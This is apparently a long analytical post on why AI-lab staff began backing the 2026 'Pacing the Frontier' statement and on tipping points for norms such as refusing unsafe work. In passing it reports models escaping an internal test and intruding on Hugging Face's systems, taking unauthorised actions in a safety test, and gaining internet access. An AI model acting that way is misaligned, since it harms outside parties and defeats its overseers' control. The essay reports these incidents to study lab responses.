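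Looking only at researchers who kept quiet last week doesn't help, since the figures are then 27% and 16%. Shalizi and Thomas show that observers generally can't separate influence from homophily unless they have measured the traits responsible for people's friendships or their behaviour, or are willing to make strong assumptions. Those traits are hard to measure. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and then both gain weight. A researcher with no record of the injuries might conclude that weight gain is contagious.

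### Rival explanations for 2026

At least five other explanations compete with influence among colleagues, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Influence among colleagues | A researcher becomes more likely to speak after her own teammates do, even without fresh news |
| Shared shock | Everyone who heard the news reacts at about the same time, including people with no contacts in the labs, and the reaction then fades |
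| New technical evidence | People who test AI systems change first, before any public accident, and their private estimates of the risk go up and stay up |
| Permission from executives | Staff speak up soon after their own leaders do, and keep quiet where leaders object |
| Commercial or regulatory interest | Companies support limits that also bind their rivals, and resist those that would be expensive for them |
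| Turnover of staff | New arrivals account for the increase, and people employed throughout don't change |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a shock may start a cascade by making it slightly easier for everyone to speak. David Krueger, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people who signed the July statement probably had "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

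### The week in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and intruded on Hugging Face's systems. Lab staff published "Pacing the Frontier" seven days later, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

This timing fits a shared shock, and so does some of what people said. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about a federal bill on audits and incident reporting, describes AI oversight going from a fringe issue to a serious subject of debate in Washington in a week. But politicians may have been reacting to the labs' warnings as well as to events.

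However, the statement's request predates the break-in. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and argued that the world lacked the tools to pace this acceleration deliberately. The July statement makes almost the same argument in similar words and doesn't mention the break-in. The break-in may explain why so many people signed that week, but it can't be the source of the idea.

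Technical evidence had been accumulating since at least April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, commented on the statement's website that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Dawn Song of Meta cited her work testing whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. If evidence was the main cause, people who test AI systems should have signed first. Both were on the launch-day list with more than a thousand others, but the list doesn't show who signed earliest. The break-in was also technical evidence, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

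The shock alone would not explain how the response differed between companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn estimates of workforce size, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. One might expect the strongest reaction at OpenAI, whose models had caused the damage. The ranking fits executive support better, since Anthropic's chief executive signed, while OpenAI's most senior signatories were its chief scientist and chief research officer. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Meta's signatories signed without Mark Zuckerberg's support, so a chief executive's support can't have been essential.

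The companies' public endorsements came too late to have caused the launch-day signatures, but private encouragement could have caused them. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and an employee who knew this before she signed had little reason to fear her manager's reaction.

Turnover can't explain a change within one week, because hardly anyone joins or leaves a company in that time. But it might explain why Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's. For example, Jacob Coxon appears on the launch-day list as an Anthropic employee, about three months after he joined from OpenAI. His signature raised Anthropic's total by one even if none of his new colleagues had changed their minds.

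If the published list had set off a cascade, signatures should have come in faster and faster. The total rose by 90 in the first day after the launch and by 100 over the next four days, and a later copy of the site lists 1,386, only 62 more. This looks like a reaction dying down, though the organisers may already have reached most of the people who were willing to sign. Any cascade among the first 1,134 signatures would have happened in private.

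### September's replies

More dates are available for September, when people spoke one at a time. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a shared framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon resigned two days after that, so Pachocki wasn't following him. Pachocki may have been responding to his own company's results. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the Thursday before his essay, and on the day he published it the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" (Axios).

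On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They were answering him, so he clearly influenced them, but perhaps only in when they spoke. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in an interview that summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and the others may have known that the essay was coming.

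Critics suspected commercial motives well before this. In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) added "with an eye on Wall Street" to its headline. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Both companies also had reason to prefer predictable rules that applied to everyone, because the US government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to stagger a release. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

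We would expect a company protecting its interests to support pacing in general while resisting a particular audit. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for individual employees, because an engineer with shares in a lab has little to gain from a slowdown, and Coxon gave up shares to criticise his employer.

### Whether conduct followed

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them announced four interruptions to their work.

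| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Summer, disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model during a UK AI Security Institute test |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
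| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives the details of the first two pauses, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives those of the September pause. After the summer pauses, the OpenAI employee known as "roon" asked whether they were a "success story" for the July statement. He added that next time the labs should act before they lose control of anything.

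The statement probably had little to do with OpenAI's initial response. On 29 July, one day after the statement appeared, Mowshowitz cited a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had partly halted its work. Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security in April. All three pauses announced by early October also followed accidents involving the announcing company's own models. Even without a new norm, a lab whose models have just broken into someone's servers has practical and legal reasons to stop and find out why. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the summer pauses a good first step, but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

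Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is better evidence of a change in norms. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard than it had then reached. The delay had already begun, so it did not depend on rivals agreeing to do the same. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' capabilities to alignment and safety.

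Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown.

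Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants as a legal minimum would postpone it by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the danger.

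A delay that does little for the world can still be a real sacrifice for the company, and that sacrifice is what matters for judging whether Anthropic meant it. Investors don't seem to have seen it as much of a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85. The shares were already volatile, having been below $83 the week before, and the essay contained other news. Still, if caution doesn't hurt the share price, a company may be cautious for commercial reasons.

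### Data that would separate the explanations

A shared shock best explains both the timing of the July signatures and the pauses up to October. New technical evidence better explains why Anthropic was already asking for a brake in June. Executive support and hiring could still plausibly explain the differences between labs, and commercial interest could explain the companies' endorsements. Influence among colleagues is clearest in September, when people answered one another by name. It may have been just as strong in July, but there is no way to tell from the published lists.

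The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" could probably learn much more from their own records. If they kept the time of each signature, they could count the people who signed before 21 July and so could not have been reacting to OpenAI's disclosure. They also know how much they told each person about who else had signed.

Labs could poll employees every month about how dangerous they think AI is, what they think their colleagues believe, and what they think their colleagues expect of them. Polling the same people each time would remove the effect of turnover. If their estimates of the danger jumped after an accident and then fell back, that would suggest a temporary reaction to the shock, whereas a lasting rise would suggest that they found the evidence persuasive. If only their beliefs about their colleagues changed before they began to speak about the danger, their colleagues' influence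 would be the more likely explanation.

A map of who works with whom would also help, if the analysis allowed for homophily. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method that compares a person's friend with someone equally similar who could not have influenced them. The 267 anonymous signatories on the launch-day list might serve as the comparison group. If a researcher is more likely to sign after a close colleague signs openly than after one signs anonymously, the colleague's example probably influenced the decision. This would work only if anonymous signatories had not told their close colleagues, and the organisers would have to do the analysis themselves so that employers never saw the names.

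Manski concluded that observing behaviour is not enough, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons. The signatories' comments provide some reasons, but people who follow the crowd may not realise it or want to admit it. An experiment would be more reliable. The organisers of the next letter could tell a random half of the people they invite how many of their colleagues have already signed. If 20% of the uninformed half signed and 26% of the informed half did, 1,000 people in each half would be enough to detect the difference, which would be about three times its standard error. Both halves would have read the same news and had equally like-minded friends, so those factors could not explain the difference.

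## Where the tipping points lie

If researchers influence one another, a norm may have a tipping point. Scholars have put it at 10%, 25% and a third of a population, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, gives estimates from 3.5% to 40%. These figures are hard to compare with the share of a lab's staff who signed a letter, because they come from studies of governments, simulated agents and paid strangers, where the stakes were very different.

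### A third, a tenth and a quarter

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them, drawing on cases such as women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel land mines. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported the ban, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. Because both norms succeeded, they can't show whether other norms reached a third of states and then stalled, which would count against the figure. A third is also meant as a minimum, so reaching it does not guarantee a cascade.

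The 10% figure comes from a computer model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Each agent in the model holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority who hold A and never change. With a minority just under 10%, about 65% of the population still hold only B after the early changes settle down, and the time A needs to take over grows exponentially with the size of the population. With a larger minority, A takes over quickly even in a big population.

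Small changes to such models change the tipping point a lot. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when agents differ in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), agents talk in groups and don't always accept what the group agrees on. Under those conditions, one committed agent out of 327 (0.3%) can convert everybody.

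The 25% figure comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired players at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. Partners who typed the same name earned money, and those who didn't lost some. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

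In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most players switched. One extra confederate made the difference between failure and success in one pair of groups. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which puts the tipping point for this task in a narrow range, though there were only ten groups.

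Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal. In their model, players choose the name that has worked best in their last dozen or so interactions, which puts the tipping point at about 24%. The tipping point would be higher if players had longer memories.

### From naming faces to risking a career

A name for a face is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, because nobody is tempted to break it and nobody minds which name the group settles on. A player who tries the new name too early loses a little money and can go back to the old one in the next round. An engineer who refuses to train a model may lose her job, and she can't quickly take the refusal back. Xie and colleagues write that their model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinions.

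The committed minorities were also unusually secure, because nobody could fire a confederate or offer one a promotion for giving up. Lab staff who speak out, by contrast, can lose both their jobs and their contact with colleagues. Random pairing let the confederates meet everyone, whereas researchers mostly meet their own teams.

Tipping is easier for researchers in some ways. A player in the experiment earns money only by matching her partner, while a researcher can talk about extinction even if her colleagues prefer not to. Centola and colleagues modelled people who were biased towards the old convention and found that a committed minority would need to be only slightly larger to convert them, though that bias is much weaker than the fear of losing one's income.

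### What happens when deviating is expensive

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested the effect of costs directly. They defined a social norm much as Bicchieri does, and divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20. In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Players' preferences then changed one by one until nearly everyone would have earned more if the whole group had switched to green. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and the one who chose the less popular colour paid more.

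Let *b* be the extra reward for green, *p* the maximum penalty and *q* the share of the group already choosing green. The expected penalty for choosing green exceeds the expected penalty for choosing blue by *p*(1 − 2*q*). Green is therefore the better choice once *b* is at least *p*(1 − 2*q*), which happens when

*q* = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The tipping point is 30% if the reward is 40% of the maximum penalty, and 43% if the reward is 14% of it. Andreoni and colleagues varied the reward and the penalty, and in some groups also what players knew.

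| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline plus public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
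| Baseline plus a bonus for moving first | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

A higher penalty for deviating prevented the change rather than just slowing it. The team's later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports that no more than 20% of players in any baseline group ever chose green at the same time, although nearly all of them eventually preferred it. The model predicts that groups will usually reach the tipping point unaided if it is below about 35%, and will almost never do so if it is much higher. The 35% figure is therefore the highest tipping point that a group can normally reach without help, not another estimate of the critical mass.

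Players who set the penalties themselves chose high ones and raised them over time, even when they preferred green, because they wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Similarly, people in a lab might discourage a colleague from raising her worries, even when they share them, because arguments disrupt the team.

The poll changed no one's reward or penalty, and it probably worked because it gave the students reason to expect others to switch. It helped even though they knew from the start how preferences would change, so a staff poll might also help a norm tip at a lab where people already have a fair idea of one another's views.

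### What share of a lab has signed

Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy nonprofit OpenMined, made the LinkedIn-based count of "Pacing the Frontier" signatories that Mowshowitz quotes. He got the number of signatories by searching the statement's website for each company's name. The result was 4% across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The LinkedIn totals include everyone from research scientists to sales staff. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's. Those figures describe vacancies, not current staff, but they suggest that a large share of employees are not researchers. The signatories are not all researchers either, since the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists a recruiter and an account executive, among others. Many signatories gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", so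 the list doesn't show how many are researchers.

We can estimate the share of researchers who signed by multiplying the share of all staff who signed by the proportion of signatories who are researchers, then dividing by the proportion of all staff who are researchers. The last three columns use different assumptions about those two proportions.

| Company | Share of all staff | Researchers are 50% of staff, 60% of signatories | Researchers are 25% of staff, 60% of signatories | Researchers are 25% of staff, 90% of signatories |
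|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% (546 of 5,567) | 11.8% | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% (350 of 10,473) | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% (199 of 10,219) | 2.3% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

The estimate for Anthropic's researchers was just past 10%, just short of 25%, or past a third, depending on the assumptions. Defensible calculations could therefore support either the claim that Anthropic had passed a tipping point or the claim that it hadn't. OpenAI reached 10% only under the most generous assumptions.

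Google's 199 signatories also include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, so some of them don't belong in a count of Google DeepMind staff. But as a share of all Google employees, who number well over 100,000, the signatories would be below 0.2%.

The seniority of the signatories also matters. Mowshowitz writes that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed", and the signatories at Anthropic included the chief executive and four other co-founders. A junior employee who follows the founders' lead may think support is nearly unanimous, even though one in ten of all staff signed.

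Differences between teams can be just as large. In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, 60 of the 100 safety researchers sign, along with 60 of the 400 researchers who build the models and 40 of the remaining 1,500 employees. That is 60% of the safety team, 15% of the researchers who build the models, 24% of all researchers and 8% of all staff. For an engineer deciding whether to speak up, the relevant group is her reference network, which may be a team of eight.

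People who haven't signed also differ from the players who kept using the old name. Those players actively supported the old convention in every round, while a researcher who didn't sign may not have been invited to. If the organisers reached only half of Anthropic's staff, nearly 20% of those they reached had signed. Not all the signatories were committed in Xie and colleagues' sense, either. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was proud to have signed, but added, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

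### Four norms, four tipping points

Andreoni and colleagues' formula never gives a tipping point above 50%, because once half the group has switched, the penalty falls more heavily on those who haven't. This is reasonable for disapproval, which can turn against the people who used to express it. But some drawbacks of switching remain even when others switch too. If *c* is the size of such a drawback, the tipping point becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (*b* − *c*)/*p*.

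Suppose an engineer gains 20 from following her conscience and would suffer at most 40 from her colleagues' disapproval (these values are invented). If speaking about catastrophe has no other downside, the tipping point in a lab of people like her is 25%. If refusing an assignment also means losing 30 in pay, the tipping point for refusal is 62.5%. If it means losing 70, there is no tipping point, because she would keep working even if all her colleagues refused. A real lab might find it harder to punish 300 people than one, so part of the loss could shrink as more people refuse. Still, a lab could be past the tipping point for speaking but far below the one for refusing.

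**Discussing catastrophic risk seriously in public** probably has the lowest tipping point, because a researcher can raise the subject cautiously, see how people react and try again. Some frontier-lab teams may have passed that point, since their members discuss the danger without prompting from outside advocates. But the doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot evidently worked in a department that hadn't reached it.

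**Reporting the possible harms of one's own research** shows why it matters who counts as an adopter. In 2020, when NeurIPS required impact statements, nine in ten accepted papers attempted one. That share was far above any proposed tipping point, but most authors stopped once they no longer had to write them. Authors who comply with a rule don't create the momentum that voluntary adopters do, so an investigator would have to count only those who would write about harms unprompted.

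**Supporting limits on the pace of AI development** has a fairly low tipping point if it means signing a letter and a much higher one if it means slowing one's own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed such a letter and wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He could hold that view and still keep looking for them. Among companies, percentages mean little because there are so few frontier labs, and one lab's decision can change what all the others are willing to do.

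Companies may not keep to their stated conditions either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic's October stock market filing to mean that it would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would pace development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for its rivals.

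**Refusing or leaving work that one believes is unsafe** has the highest tipping point, if it has one. People who want to encourage it therefore need either to reduce what people lose by refusing or to arrange for many people to refuse at once.

### "I will stop if enough others do"

In a conditional pledge, each person promises to act only if a stated number of others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first. The idea suits researchers who think stopping alone would be pointless. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI creates ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

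In May 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong proposed such a pledge for lab staff in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. Signatories would stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, inspired the proposal. Biologists who had pioneered that work agreed to stop because it might prove catastrophic.

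Under the plan, organisers would first survey lab employees to find out whether any version of the pledge would attract them. They would then build a secure website, check that each signatory worked at a lab, and keep the names secret unless the condition was met. Meanwhile, the site would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs.

Suppose 120 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would stop working if at least 100 people stopped in total, and nobody would stop with fewer. Without a pledge, all 120 keep working. With a pledge to stop that takes effect once 100 people sign, all 120 can sign and stop on the same day. The pledge fails if the threshold is too high or too low. At 150 it never takes effect, and at 20 the researchers won't sign because they might have to stop with only 19 others.

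The pledge could also fail on its first day. If one in five of the 120 people backs out, the remaining 96 will be fewer than they said they needed, and they may go back to work too. The organisers could then publish the names, which would embarrass people who broke their promise but couldn't force them to keep it.

Requiring *N* signatures at every lab makes success much less likely. The proposal names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would is 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises it to 33%, but some signatories might then refuse to stop while Chinese labs continued.

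Secrecy is another weak point, since the proposer knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Suppose a researcher values taking part in a successful stoppage at 40, net of its downsides, and being exposed as a signatory at -100. If the chance of a leak is 1%, she should sign only if she thinks the pledge has at least a 2.5% chance of taking effect. People who expect the pledge to fail will therefore not sign, which makes failure more likely.

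*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* lists further obstacles. Staff on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and staff in China might come under government scrutiny. One commenter argued that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, and that a year-long stoppage would have to include people from xAI because the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind. The proposer agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect.

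Public tallies could help or hurt. They would show researchers when enough colleagues were nearly ready, much as the poll did for Andreoni and colleagues' students. But faster feedback in the same experiment reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most others were sticking with blue. A website showing 12 signatures at a lab might have the same effect. The proposer thinks even a failed pledge would be useful because it would show governments that they can't rely on the industry to regulate itself. But lab executives might also take it as evidence that they can ignore their staff's worries.

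### Finding a tipping point before anyone reaches it

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people can share reasons for change without changing, because the first to change often lose the most. A useful survey would therefore have to measure what people expect to lose as well as what they want. For each candidate norm, investigators could ask researchers what they would gain by following it, what they would lose if few colleagues did, and how much of that loss would remain if most did. They would also need to ask whose behaviour matters to each person, so that they measure adoption within the right group.

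The survey proposed on LessWrong could supply some of this if it varied *N* and *K*. Suppose 500 researchers at one lab say whether they would refuse to work on a dangerous project if various shares of their colleagues had refused. If 10% had refused, 4% would refuse too. At 20%, 12% would, and at 30%, 33% would. The tipping point, where the share who would refuse equals the share who already have, would then be about 27%. Sampling error alone could move that estimate by three or four points either way, and people may be more willing to refuse in a survey than in a meeting with their manager.

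Investigators can check for such bravado by publishing a forecast before the next letter or pledge, then comparing it with what the same people do. They could also measure how willing people are to take risks and how much they dislike conforming, both of which helped predict who moved first in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. A lab with many worried people but few risk-takers may need a larger push than its average level of concern suggests.

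Repeated measurements might give some warning too. Ecologists look for statistical signs that a sudden change is near, and Andreoni and colleagues suggest testing such methods on groups of people. One possible sign is slower recovery from small disturbances. If open talk about catastrophe dies down within a week of one accident but lasts two months after a similar one a year later, the lab may be getting close to its tipping point. The accidents would have to be similar in size because people talk longer about a worse one even when no tipping point is near.
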